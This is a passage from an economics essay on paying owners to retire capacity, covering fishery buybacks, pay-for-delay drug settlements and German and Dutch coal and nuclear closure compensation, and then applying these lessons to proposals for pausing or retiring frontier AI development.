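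The American record gives little reason to believe a government that promises a buyback will be its last. The federal government has funded at least ten buyback programmes since 1976. Washington State bought 436 salmon permits in 1995 and 1996, then another 391 in 1998. Disaster relief makes the promise even harder to keep, because a government can hardly rule out helping a fishing town in trouble again. *Fisheries Buybacks*, a 2007 book edited by Curtis and Squires, describes the result as moral hazard, because a buyback signals to owners that the government will limit their losses.

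The most direct evidence that expectations matter comes from European banks. Munro and Sumaila cite two Danish economists, Jørgensen and Jensen, who found that the European Union's scrapping payments led bankers to offer better credit terms to people investing in boats. An earlier Danish and Dutch study had suggested the same. A bank takes less risk on a loan if the government is likely to buy the boat when fishing goes badly. Jørgensen and Jensen likened solving the industry's problems with subsidies to "putting out a fire by using petrol". Their finding is about credit, though, and Munro and Sumaila don't say how many extra boats the better terms paid for.

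One possible remedy is to give each owner an individual transferable quota, a share of the total catch that the owner can use or sell. A second boat then doesn't entitle the owner to more fish, so there is much less reason to buy one. But Clark, Munro and colleagues conclude in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* that quotas can't be relied on to solve the whole problem, and suggest combining them with taxes. Regulators often hand out quotas in proportion to past catches, so people who expect a quota system may buy boats to build up a catch record.

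The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, proposes larger, ongoing buybacks as a transition from today's fishing subsidies to property rights. It accepts that buybacks alone won't end overfishing. With a permanent scheme, the government would at least be open about future buybacks, but because everyone would expect them, the scheme would depend entirely on the government keeping new boats out.

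### Idle licences in New England

Between 1995 and 1998 the US government spent $24.4 million to remove 79 boats that fished for cod, haddock and other bottom-dwelling species off New England. The boats had caught about 15 million pounds in 1996, or 19% of the total. But the government had bought less than 5% of the fishery's 1,763 permits, and hundreds of the others belonged to people who caught little or nothing. An owner didn't have to fish to keep a permit. After the buyback, 62 previously inactive boats began catching these fish.

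GAO reports that the 62 boats had over two-thirds of the capacity of the 79 that the government had bought, based on length, tonnage and engine power. But they had replaced only about 10% when measured by their actual catch in 1998. The larger figure reflects what the boats might catch if fishing improved, so it shows a future risk more than a failure of the buyout to date.

The programme's rules also let sellers use the money to buy another boat and keep fishing, in the same fishery or a different one. GAO interviewed 54 of the 73 people who had sold boats, and nine of them had used the money to buy another boat for the same fishery. Eight of those boats were catching fish there in 1998, and their combined catch had risen from 0.8 million pounds under the previous owners to 1.5 million. This undid about another 5% of the reduction. Nearly half of those interviewed were still active in the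 fishery, and nine now fished mainly for lobster, which was also overfished.

These boats do not confirm the model of expected buybacks, because the owners of idle permits could have started fishing again simply because they had fewer competitors. GAO does not suggest that anyone had obtained a permit in the hope of selling it to the government. This is slippage, as when farmers who retire one field plough another. Slippage affects the fish in much the same way as speculation but needs a different remedy. An early cut-off date for new permits would have kept out speculators, but it would not have affected idle permits that already existed.

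Buybacks also tend to remove the oldest and least efficient boats first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing*, so the fleet's fishing power falls proportionally less than its number of boats. About a quarter of the New England sellers told GAO that the programme had let them sell an old boat, or get a price that nobody else would pay. The remaining owners can then fit bigger engines and better gear.

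The Bering Sea pollock fishery avoided most of this. In 1998 Congress had the government buy 9 of the 30 factory trawlers, ships that catch and process fish on board, for $90.2 million. Congress barred any new ones except as replacements, and eight of the nine were scrapped. The owners of the other 21 formed a cooperative with a guaranteed allocation of fish, which they divided among themselves. Because they no longer had to race each other for fish, they chose to leave four more ships unused in 1999, without being paid to, and still caught their full allocation.

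Other buybacks have had similar problems. In *Do fishing vessel buyback programs work*, Holland, Gudmundsson and Gates (1999) surveyed programmes around the world and found that they had similar aims but very different designs, and that these differences had important effects on how well they worked. Munro and Sumaila cite the survey as evidence that fishing capacity gradually returns after a buyback. According to *Buybacks in Fisheries*, profits can also rise at first but don't necessarily last. It also describes a buyback that Italy ran on its own, which left other countries free to expand. Washington State's buyback of salmon permits had the same problem within the United States. Of the people who sold their permits, 49 went on catching salmon in Oregon and 180 in Alaska, and the Oregon group's salmon catch rose by more than 70% between 1994 and 1998.

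### A buyback that the remaining fishers paid for

Owners have less to gain from inflating a buyback if the remaining fleet pays for it. In 2003 a $46 million buyback on the US West Coast permanently removed 91 boats that trawled for groundfish such as sole and sablefish. Some of the boats also held permits for crab and shrimp. The government contributed $10 million and lent the other $36 million, which the remaining fishers were to repay over 30 years through a fee on the fish they landed. Holland, Steiner and Warlick, in *Can vessel buybacks pay off*, checked whether the buyback was worth what the fishers paid.

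The government chose the boats by reverse auction, in which sellers bid the lowest payment they would accept. It divided each bid by the boat's average yearly earnings in its three best years between 1998 and 2001, and favoured the lowest results. Suppose one owner asks for $500,000 and had earned $250,000 a year, while another asks for $300,000 and had earned $100,000. The first scores 2 and the second 3, so the government would prefer the first boat even though it costs more. An owner with an idle licence would have had to ask for almost nothing to compete. Because the earnings predated the auction, nobody could improve a score by fishing harder in 2003.

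Once the remaining owners knew how many permits and how much fishing history they would be buying, they voted on whether to accept the debt, and more than 85% of the votes were in favour. The regulator also set a control date, so catches made after 2003 earned no extra share when it introduced quotas in 2011. The quota that would have gone to the 91 boats went to those that had stayed. This was around 40% of the total for many species, including northern sablefish and petrale sole, but less than 6% for Pacific whiting.

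The table compares the yearly value of this additional quota with the fees that the owners paid, averaged over 2011 to 2014.

| | Whiting | Other groundfish | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees paid | $1.86 million | $1.44 million | $3.31 million |
| Profit from the extra quota, after variable costs such as fuel and wages | $0.68 million | $4.57 million | $5.25 million |
| Profit after fixed costs as well | $0.24 million | $2.13 million | $2.37 million |
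| Market value of the extra quota | $0.57 million | $3.51 million | $4.08 million |

Holland and colleagues conclude that the fleet as a whole probably gained. Profit after fixed costs looks too small to cover the fees, but it understates the benefit because fixed costs, such as the engine, don't rise when a boat catches more fish. The fees in these years were also higher than the repayment schedule required, which shortens the loan. But the whiting boats clearly lost, since they paid the same 5% fee for very little extra quota. When owners leased out their quota, the crews who leased it paid the fee on every landing and the owners paid nothing directly.

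The study cannot show what would have happened without the buyback. Dale Squires, who reviewed fishery buybacks in 2010, credits this one with restoring profits and helping the industry agree on quotas. But after the quotas began, owners also cut the fleet without being paid to, and the number of active boats outside the whiting fishery fell from 119 in 2009 to 83 in 2014. Some of the 91 boats might also have left without payment, though at least eight years later.

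The fee system for repaying the debts started late, and between 2006 and 2010 the fees covered the interest but none of the principal, so the groundfish debt had grown from $28.4 million to more than $32.5 million by 2011. Fishers then began paying it down ahead of schedule. They had nearly repaid the smaller crab and shrimp debts by 2016.

The incentives depend on who would have paid for an inflated claim. On the West Coast, it would mostly have been neighbouring boat owners, who knew the boats and had a vote. But owners will accept this arrangement only if they don't expect a better one. Norwegian boat owners dropped a preliminary plan to finance a buyback themselves when they learned that the government was prepared to use public money.

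### Entering a market in order to leave it

A company can also pay a competitor to go away. *Entry for Buyout* (Rasmusen 1988) showed that such buyouts can attract a firm to a market where it would otherwise lose money. The textbook chapter *Entry* (Rasmusen 2003) gives an example with one established firm and one possible entrant. The market price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. Each unit of capacity costs 10 to build, each unit of output costs another 10 to make, and a firm that stays in business pays a fixed cost of 601.

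The entrant builds 30 units of capacity for 300. If the two firms compete, each sells 30 units at a price of 40, and the entrant earns

30 × (40 − 10) − 601 = 299

This is 1 less than it spent on capacity, so a firm that expected to compete would stay out.

But the established firm could earn much more alone. If it buys the entrant, it can cut total sales from 60 units to 45, which raises the price to 55. It then earns 1,424, which is 826 more than the 598 the two firms earn together as competitors. If they split that gain equally, the entrant receives 413 on top of the 299 it would have earned by competing, a total of 712. Entering the market cost it 300, so it makes a profit of 412 on a business that would have lost money without the buyout.

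The established firm would like to announce that it never buys competitors, but nobody would believe it, for the same reason that boat owners doubt a government's promise. Once the entrant's factory exists, the established firm ends up with 712 if it buys the entrant and 299 if it refuses. Building a lot of capacity to deter entrants doesn't help either, because the threat of ruinously low prices makes the buyout more valuable.

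In this example the public gains slightly overall. The established firm expects to be threatened, so it builds less capacity of its own. The two firms end up with 60 units of capacity and use 45, wasting 15, but customers pay 55 instead of the 60 a secure monopolist would charge. Customers gain 212.5 while the firms lose 175. Rasmusen notes that other numbers would give the opposite result. If the product were hazardous, the additional output would also count as a loss.

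Rasmusen also found that entering a market in order to be bought out works less well when there are many possible entrants. A company that buys out one competitor gains little if another takes its place, so it offers only a small sum, which discourages anyone from entering first. Having several established firms in the market can have a similar effect. A government buying boats has no such restraint, and in Munro and Sumaila's example it pays $1.1 million for every surplus boat, however many there are. A company spending its own money is therefore less likely to attract many entrants than a public fund committed to removing all of the excess.

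Clear cases of firms entering a market in order to be bought out are hard to find. One reason may be that antitrust authorities often object when a dominant firm buys a direct competitor.

### Paying generic drug makers to stay out

The best-documented payments of a similar kind come from the American drug industry. A company that wants to sell a cheap generic copy of a patented drug can apply for approval by arguing that the patent is invalid or doesn't cover its copy. The patent holder usually sues. The first company to apply can earn a 180-day period when later applicants must stay off the market, which may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

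If the generic company wins, the price of the drug falls, and patients and insurers get much of the benefit. The two companies can often earn more by settling, with the patent holder paying the challenger to stay out of the market for some years. As in Rasmusen's example, a monopoly earns more than two competitors do together, so the companies can share the extra profit.

Cephalon made Provigil, a drug for sleep disorders such as narcolepsy. In 2005 and 2006 it settled with four generic companies, which agreed to keep their copies off the market until 2012. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, sued in 2008, alleging that Cephalon had paid the four companies more than $200 million. The case ended in 2015 with a settlement of $1.2 billion.

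*FTC v. Actavis* (2013) concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel sold by Solvay. Actavis had challenged the patent and received approval for its copy, but agreed not to sell it until August 2015, more than five years before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors, while the FTC said those services were worth little. By five votes to three, the Supreme Court held that a large, unexplained payment like this can violate antitrust law even if the delay ends before the patent does. It refused to presume that every such payment is illegal, so judges have to examine each one. AI developers who paid each other to pause could face similar scrutiny.

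These cases prove that companies paid competitors to delay, but not that the payments attracted more challengers. The incentive does exist, because the possibility that the patent holder will pay to settle can make a challenge worth its cost even when the chance of winning in court would not.

The Provigil challengers probably didn't need that encouragement. All four had applied in December 2002, on the first day the law allowed and three years before the first settlement. That suggests they were racing for the 180 days, although they may also have hoped for a payment. Their case also had merit, since a court found the Provigil patent invalid in 2011 in a suit involving another generic company. Rasmusen's entrant, by contrast, would have lost money without a buyout.

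The courts in the AndroGel case disagreed about whether payments would attract more challengers. The appeals court had reasoned that a patent holder who paid off one challenger would soon face others, until the payments used up its monopoly profits. The Supreme Court replied that later challengers can't win the 180 days, so they have much less to gain and paying the first challenger will not necessarily attract them. Both arguments are theoretical. Testing them would require checking whether companies brought fewer challenges to strong patents after 2013, when the ruling made payments riskier, while allowing for changes in which drugs were losing their protection.

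## Power companies paid to close coal and nuclear plants

A drug company that pays a rival to stay off the market can roughly estimate what the rival would earn, because it sells the same drug. A government that pays a power company to close a plant relies much more on what the company tells it about the plant's earnings. Germany faced this problem in 2020, when it passed a law to end coal power by 2038. It bought out hard-coal plants by auction but negotiated with the owners of its large lignite plants, and paid the two groups on very different terms.

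### Two routes out of coal

The law capped coal capacity in the market at 30 gigawatts at the end of 2022, 17 gigawatts in April 2030 and zero after 2038. Owners of hard-coal plants and small lignite plants could bid for payments to close in a series of reverse auctions, under a price ceiling that fell over time. Once the auctions ended, the network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, would order the oldest remaining plants to stop burning coal without compensation. The law, listed in the Bundestag's *Drucksache 392/20* (2020), also banned new coal plants, so nobody could build one just to be paid to close it.

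Lignite is a soft brown coal with too little energy per tonne to be worth transporting far, so each plant burns what its owner mines nearby. Closing a plant therefore means replanning a mine. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), the German government gave this as one reason for not using auctions to close the large lignite plants. The other was that two companies, RWE in the Rhineland and LEAG in the east, owned about 90% of the country's lignite capacity. Under the law, the government promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion.

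### What the auctions paid

The first auction drew far more bids than the government needed. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020) lists the 11 winning bids, and Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure* gives the prices. The second auction, described in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021), also drew more bids than the government could accept. The seventh and last auction drew too few. The table shows these three rounds.

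| Results announced | Capacity wanted | Capacity accepted | Winning bids | Price per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 4,000 MW | 4,788 MW | 11 | €6,047 to €150,000, average €66,259 |
| April 2021 | 1,500 MW | 1,514 MW | 3 | highest bid "well below" the ceiling |
| August 2023 | 542 MW | about 280 MW | 6 | €45,000 to €85,200 |

The ceiling in the first round was €165,000 per megawatt. Paying every winner that much would have cost €790 million, but the round cost about €317 million. American farmers had quickly learned to bid exactly the maximum rent for their land, and their government accepted every eligible bid at or below that maximum. The German government, however, wanted a fixed number of megawatts, so an owner who bid the ceiling risked losing to a lower bidder.

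The lowest bid was €6,047 per megawatt, or about €600,000 for 100 megawatts. An owner willing to close a plant for that amount can't have expected to make much money by keeping it open. Another owner received almost 25 times as much per megawatt. The government could not have worked out beforehand which plants were nearly worthless to their owners, and the owners would have had no reason to admit it in a negotiation.

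Competition later weakened, and the third round also drew too few bids. The government was still on course to meet its target, partly because some owners outside the scheme were closing plants or converting them to other fuels, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). In the last round every bidder won and the highest was paid the full €85,200 it asked for. The lowest bidder asked for €45,000 and would still have won if it had asked for more.

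But owners who stayed out of the last auction risked being closed without payment. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) explains that the regulator made up the missing 262 megawatts by banning coal at the oldest plant on its list, a unit of nearly 780 megawatts owned by the power company EnBW, which received nothing for it. Over all seven rounds, the government paid the owners of 41 plants with a combined capacity of about 10.7 gigawatts to stop burning coal, and the regulator closed three other plants without payment.

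The last auction winners had to stop burning coal by 2 March 2026, but owners had to keep a plant in reserve for emergencies if the grid operators considered it essential. In September 2025, the Bundesnetzagentur announced that no unpaid closures were necessary for 2028 because enough plants had already left the market, many of them through the auctions (*Coal phase-out*, 2025). Some plants left without payment, which suggests that some of the auction winners would also have closed anyway, though the threat of an unpaid order may have hastened all of these closures.

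### Three owners who know what their plants are worth

An invented example shows how an owner profits from private knowledge and how much an auction helps. Plants A, B and C are the same size. Over the rest of their lives, A will earn nothing, B €20 million and C €50 million. Each owner knows what its plant will earn, but the government knows only that a plant of this kind might earn up to €100 million. The government wants to close two of the three.

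If the government negotiates, every owner can claim a loss of €100 million, and the government can't prove otherwise. Closing A and B then costs the government €200 million, although their owners lose only €20 million in total.

Suppose the government instead holds an auction with a ceiling of €100 million, takes the two lowest bids and pays the winners what they asked. The owners of A and B know their competitors well enough to know that C's owner won't sell for less than €50 million, so they can each bid just under that and win. The government then pays about €100 million in total, which is half the negotiated price but still five times what the owners lose by closing. A's owner gets nearly €50 million for closing a worthless plant. If A was going to close anyway, the government has paid about €100 million for one additional closure.

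The auction saves money only because C might win. If the government wanted all three plants, each owner could bid the ceiling. If one company owned both B and C, the government would have to buy at least one of them, so the company could ask €100 million for each, and A's owner could ask for almost as much. This supports the German government's view that an auction with two large lignite companies would have achieved little.

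The threat of an unpaid closure lowers the bids. Suppose the government will close any unsold plant without payment in a few years, and that C would earn only €20 million before then. C's owner would accept anything above €20 million, so A and B have to bid less than that to win, and the bill drops to about €40 million. The saving comes partly at the expense of C's owner, who eventually loses €30 million without compensation.

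Even if an auction pays little, the owner of a loss-making plant may keep it open until then in order to be paid for closing it. Germany held its first auction within months of passing the law, which left owners little time to delay closures for this reason, but a government commission had recommended auctions in January 2019, so owners could have expected them before the law passed.

### What RWE said it would lose

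RWE told the European Commission that closing its lignite plants early would cost it €8.7 billion, including €5.5 billion in lost profits and €3.2 billion in extra costs. Greenpeace calculated that the company could justify €154 million at most. The government had agreed to pay €2.6 billion, about 17 times Greenpeace's maximum.

The units to be closed had a combined capacity of about 8.8 gigawatts, so RWE was to receive roughly €295,000 per megawatt. That was more than four times the average price in the first hard-coal auction and almost 80% above that auction's price ceiling. Lignite plants are cheaper to run than hard-coal plants, and the payment also had to cover changes to the mines, so RWE had a case for more money. But nobody was offering to close a lignite plant for less, so the government couldn't tell how much more RWE needed.

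A calculation of forgone profit depends on forecasts, and small changes to them can change the result greatly. Greenpeace objected that the government had chosen its electricity and carbon prices arbitrarily and had assumed that closing plants would save none of their fixed costs. Greenpeace argued that closing a plant saves almost all of its fixed costs and about a fifth of the mine's. It also thought three years of lost profit was enough, whereas the government had allowed four or five.

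The European Commission had to approve the payments because EU law restricts subsidies that distort competition. It opened a formal investigation in March 2021 and questioned the government's calculation. The government had assumed that, without the law, the lignite plants would have run for another 48 to 70 years, although 13 of RWE's 16 units dated from the mid-1970s or earlier. It had also used carbon prices forecast in 2018, before a sharp rise, and had given separate figures for only two units.

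The Commission also questioned the baseline for LEAG. According to the government's figures, LEAG's lost profits exceeded its compensation only if the company would otherwise have expanded its mines into two new areas. Consultants whose study the government had submitted did not consider the expansion necessary. A plan to expand could therefore support a larger claim even if LEAG never mined the extra coal.

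### A new calculation for the same sum

In 2022 Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its cuts to gas supplies pushed electricity prices far above forecasts. The average day-ahead price in Germany rose from about €31 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235 in 2022. Lignite became very profitable, even though the price of a carbon permit had more than tripled.

In October 2022 RWE and the government changed the deal so that three of the company's newest units would close in 2030 instead of 2038, while two older ones would run for another 15 months to save gas. The total payment stayed at €2.6 billion. The government explained that the older units' extra earnings helped offset the newer units' lost earnings after 2030. This suggests that neither side expected very large profits from lignite in the 2030s, which is hard to reconcile with the first calculation, which extended decades ahead.

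The government then replaced that calculation with a much shorter one. It covered nine units that had closed or would close by March 2025 and counted their lost profits only up to 2026. For the units already closed, it used the electricity and carbon prices that traders expected just before each closure. For the others, it used futures prices from two weeks in autumn 2022. The lost profits came to about €2.2 billion in present value, compared with about €1.7 billion for the compensation, which RWE would receive in instalments until 2029.

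The new method relied on market prices that anyone could check, and it left out some income, such as sales of heat. The Commission had doubted that the first unit RWE closed could keep running under stricter pollution rules, and the new method showed no lost profit for that unit. But eight local energy companies complained that the government was using wartime prices to justify a sum it had promised in very different conditions. They had a point, because the revised figures show that the plants would probably have made good money after 2021, which nobody expected when RWE and the government agreed on the €2.6 billion.

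### Would the plants have closed anyway?

Environmental groups and smaller power companies argued that the government was paying for closures that the market would have caused anyway. The Climate Action Network cited estimates that almost half of Germany's lignite fleet was losing cash. The European Environmental Bureau noted that coal plants worldwide had closed at an average age of 46, and calculated that the deal brought closure forward for only 3 of 15 RWE units. Two local companies said the prospect of compensation was even keeping plants on the grid that would otherwise have closed long ago (the persistence effect).

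RWE replied that it had already spent the money on its mines and plants, so closure should depend only on whether a plant earned more than it cost to keep running. Lignite was cheap to dig, and Germany was giving up nuclear power as well. RWE added that cutting coal output would force it to replan the mines at great expense, so it might run a plant even when the plant's earnings looked too low. The government similarly argued that lignite's operating costs were so low that cleaner gas plants would leave the market first.

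The price shock of 2022 supported RWE's side, at least for the first few years. It is much weaker evidence about the 2030s, when rising carbon prices might well have closed the plants without any payment. RWE's point about the mines supports the view that the plants would have stayed open, but not that they would have made a profit, because a company might run a loss-making plant to avoid the cost of changing its mine.

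### A payment that the law did not require

The Commission approved the RWE payment in December 2023. Agence Europe's *European Commission approves a German measure worth €2.6 billion* reports that the Commission found the aid necessary, appropriate and proportionate. The Commission had also concluded that German law would not have required the government to pay RWE anything, but EU rules allow a government to compensate the owner of a profitable coal plant for lost profit even if the owner has no right to compensation.

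German constitutional law treats an order to close a plant as a limit on how the owner may use the property, not as an expropriation, since the owner keeps the land and the buildings. Owners can demand compensation only if the limit places an exceptional burden on them, and even then the government should first try to ease that burden in other ways, such as by giving them time to adapt. American courts reach a similar result by weighing an owner's losses and expectations.

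RWE was in a weak position on each point. Fourteen of its 16 units would have been fully written off in its accounts by the time they closed. The other two, which opened in 2012, would still have a book value of about €570 million in 2030, but RWE had more than seven years' notice of their closure. Refunding only what RWE had not yet recovered from its plants would have cost the government less than a quarter of €2.6 billion.

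The government said it had also paid for RWE and LEAG to give up the right to sue in German courts or before international tribunals, and for a fixed closure timetable that nobody would challenge. It admitted in a report to the Commission that the waiver was hard to value. This gives a company another way to overclaim, because it can threaten a large lawsuit, even one it would probably lose, and demand more money for giving up the right to sue.

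RWE resisted any later adjustment of the €2.6 billion, arguing that both sides had signed the deal as a final settlement. LEAG also wanted a fixed sum but did not get one. World Energy reports that about €1.2 billion of its compensation is for social costs and reworking the mines, while about €550 million for lost earnings can change with electricity and carbon prices and the final closing date. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* describes an approved formula for the lost earnings.

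This kind of formula removes much of the benefit of an optimistic forecast. If LEAG predicts high electricity prices and they turn out to be low, it receives less. LEAG can still gain by understating its operating costs, which are harder for outsiders to check than market prices. Most of the money is also not tied to the market. The Bundestag approved the amended contract on 6 November 2025, and the Commission cleared it 12 days later (Leuschner, 2025, *November 2025*). Clean Energy Wire reports that LEAG's plants are due to close in stages between 2028 and 2038.

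### Nuclear plants and a broken promise

LEAG argued that it deserved generous treatment because the owners of Germany's nuclear plants had received it. The owners' case began with a 2002 law that phased out nuclear power by limiting how much more electricity each reactor could produce. In 2010 a new government raised these limits, which extended the reactors' lives. A few months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the government cancelled the increase and set a closing date for every reactor.

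In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the faster exit but found that the government owed the companies some compensation. It distinguished between several things that the owners might have expected:

- The court protected the electricity amounts from 2002 where a company could no longer use them before the new closing dates. The companies had accepted the original exit in return for these amounts.
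- It protected money that companies had spent on their reactors because of the 2010 extension, if the reversal had made it worthless. This applied only to spending between the extension and the government's change of course in March 2011.
- It did not protect the profits that the companies would have made from the extra electricity they had been granted in 2010. The government had given them this electricity as a matter of policy, and could take it back.

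Under the ruling, a company that spent €30 million on reactor upgrades during those months, expecting to earn €200 million from the extension, could ask for whatever part of the €30 million it had lost, but not for the €200 million. This gives owners little reason to exaggerate their future profits, though it does give them a reason to spend freely whenever the government makes a promise. The short window limited that moral hazard, since after March 2011 nobody could claim to be relying on the extension.

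It took more than four years after the ruling to agree on compensation. The Constitutional Court had to intervene again in September 2020 because parliament's first attempt at a compensation law was inadequate. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall about €2.4 billion in total for electricity they could no longer produce and investments they had lost. In return, the companies ended all their lawsuits over the nuclear exit. The last German reactors closed in April 2023.

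The European Commission rejected the comparison with lignite because no law had guaranteed that RWE or LEAG could burn a certain amount of coal. It considered a 2009 German case a better comparison. In that case, a farmer had a permit for keeping laying hens that predated stricter welfare rules, and had expected to take 15 to 20 years to earn back the investment. The court ruled against the farmer, holding that nobody has a right to be shielded from a change in the law until they have earned back an investment. It also held that the farmer should have seen the change coming because people were already discussing the treatment of hens when the permit was issued.

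By the same reasoning, the Commission thought lignite companies had received plenty of warning. Germany adopted its first national climate target in 1995 and decided in 2007 to cut emissions by 40%. A legal study for the environment ministry considered 2010 a turning point, because the government was by then planning to use fossil fuels mainly as a backup. Owners who invested after that date had little claim to protection. The study estimated that a coal plant takes about 25 years to pay for itself, and recommended one or two years' notice before closing even plants that had already done so.

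Foreseeability is a useful ground for refusing payment because it excludes exactly those investors who might build something in the hope of compensation. Anyone expecting a buyout must also have foreseen a ban. But the test is vague. An owner can't tell from a climate target for the whole economy when a particular plant will have to close, and after a ban almost any earlier warning can look clear. German governments also allowed companies to open new lignite units in 2012, which an owner could reasonably have taken as a sign that the units had a future.

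### Time instead of money in the Netherlands

The Dutch government relied more heavily on this argument. A 2019 law banned the use of coal for electricity and gave the newest plants until 2030 to close or switch to another fuel. Only the Hemweg plant in Amsterdam had to stop almost at once, and its owner was the only one to receive compensation, according to evidence the environmental law group ClientEarth gave the Commission.

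RWE and the German company Uniper had each opened a large coal plant in the Netherlands only a few years earlier. They brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign investors in energy projects sue governments before international tribunals, but later withdrew them. They also sued in Dutch courts, and in November 2022 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the government did not have to compensate them. The court found that the companies could have foreseen, when they decided to build, that the government might restrict coal plants to cut emissions, and that the law gave them reasonable time to adapt.

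RWE negotiated €2.6 billion for a group of mostly old plants in Germany, but the Dutch court awarded it nothing for a nearly new one. The German government argued that the countries were not comparable, because Dutch plants burn imported hard coal and have no mines attached. That is a fair reason to treat miners and mining regions differently, but a weaker reason for Germany to pay for lost profits.

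A transition period is a form of compensation. Suppose an owner still has to recover €200 million from a plant that earns €25 million a year. Ignoring interest, eight more years of operation are worth as much to the owner as €200 million in cash. The government doesn't need to know the plant's profits, and the owner can't get a larger cash payment by overstating them. But the owner might understate them to get more time.

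Allowing the extra years saves public money but causes more pollution. This can be acceptable for a coal plant, which does its damage gradually and has neighbours and customers who need time to adjust. It would be a poor choice for a hazard that might cause a disaster at any moment, because the owner could keep running it during the transition. The Dutch government made this distinction to some extent when it closed Hemweg quickly and compensated its owner, while giving the newer plants time but no money.

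## What has been proposed for AI developers

Most plans for halting frontier AI set out what owners must stop doing and offer little in return, so they resemble the Dutch coal law more than the German one. The plans are essays, economic models and draft treaties. None is a funded programme or a standing offer to pay a developer for a pause (a temporary halt) or a retirement (the permanent withdrawal of a model). Where the plans include rewards for restraint, these usually go to governments, for instance as access to AI systems or a share of future wealth.

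### Buying the companies or paying the researchers

No charitable fund could afford to buy the leading AI companies and close them. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the two companies filed to list their shares in June 2026 amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. At $1 trillion each, the two would cost ten times the $200 billion research portfolio that Congress manages.

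The fund would also gain little time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Closing two companies would gain less time than that, because Google and the other American developers would carry on. This slippage would happen faster than it does on farms or at sea.

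Paying the people in charge would not help much either. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* argues that Sam Altman could not shut OpenAI down even if he wanted to, because the company and its backer Microsoft would resist and might replace him with someone who would keep the money coming in. The piece appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far more capable than humans would wipe out humanity.

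Researchers might be a better target than companies, since few people can run a frontier project. David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI lab, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a frontier project's computing budget, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website. Paying 150 people $20 million each to do something else would cost $3 billion a year, a tiny fraction of what the companies would cost.

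The obvious objection is that this would encourage more people to try to qualify for the payments. The companies would promote the next 150 researchers, who could then expect offers too. For a student with a one-in-ten chance of getting that far, this could add $2 million a year to the expected rewards of the career. Founders would have a similar reason to start new AI companies, like the firm in Rasmusen's model that enters a market to be bought out. The fund could refuse to pay anyone who wasn't on its original list, but then it would have no way to deal with the replacements.

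Paying scientists to leave dangerous work has a precedent. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. But their old employer was no longer hiring, whereas AI companies would compete with the fund for every researcher on its list.

### Treaties that leave out the owners

The draft treaty on the book's website would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. That is about a quarter of the computation that Scher and colleagues estimate went into training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from a new international agency, which could order a pause if a model looked dangerous.

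The treaty would also give governments 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that the agency monitors. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Owners could sell working chips to another approved site, but would need permission to destroy them or strip them for parts. A company with $500 million of chips whose use inspectors could not verify would therefore have to leave them idle or sell them, probably for much less than it had paid.

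None of these articles pays the owner, though the draft does promise incentives to whistleblowers who report hidden chips or banned training. Scher and colleagues, whose agreement has similar limits, acknowledge that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They suggest offering countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join, and sanctioning those that still refuse.

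In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a more permissive scenario that describes what the group would like to happen. Scott Alexander summarizes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China move their chips to licensed data centres where each can inspect the other's work. Existing companies keep training and selling models, but only up to a ceiling that both governments raise at the same pace. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth.

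Developers in Plan A keep a business, which compensates them much as extra years of operation compensated the owners of the newer Dutch coal plants. But they don't stop, so the plan relies on inspectors and the ceiling to keep the remaining activity safe. That is harder than checking that a coal plant has closed.

### Developers who would profit from a pause

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a "hardwired pause" in an article in Mint in 2026. Governments would halt production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips that run approved ones. In some of the allowed chips, the manufacturer builds a particular model into the circuits. Owners of older chips would gradually have to retire them. The professors don't discuss paying those owners, but they warn that developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stop them from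 exploiting their position.

The warning matters for compensation because a general pause could make developers richer. Schneier and Sanders point out that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. Suppose a company spends $4 billion training a model that earns $1 billion a month after running costs, and a rival overtakes it after five months. The company earns $5 billion, which is $1 billion more than it spent on training. If a pause keeps the model at the frontier for three years, the company could earn $36 billion and save the cost of training a successor.

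That is an upper limit, because several similar models would still compete and drive prices down. But a government that compensated this company for its cancelled training run might be paying it for a rule that raised its profits. That would repeat the mistake Oregon's local governments made when they valued each property as if it alone were exempt from the planning rules. A developer may lose nearly everything if it has to stop while its rivals continue, but little if they all stop together.

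A hardwired pause would affect chip owners and manufacturers differently from developers. A data centre full of training chips would lose value even if the companies that rent it did well. Compensation for "the AI industry" could therefore reach the wrong companies. Developers who expected a freeze would also want to finish their largest model just before it, as landowners logged their pines before woodpeckers moved in.

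### Nationalizing companies that fail

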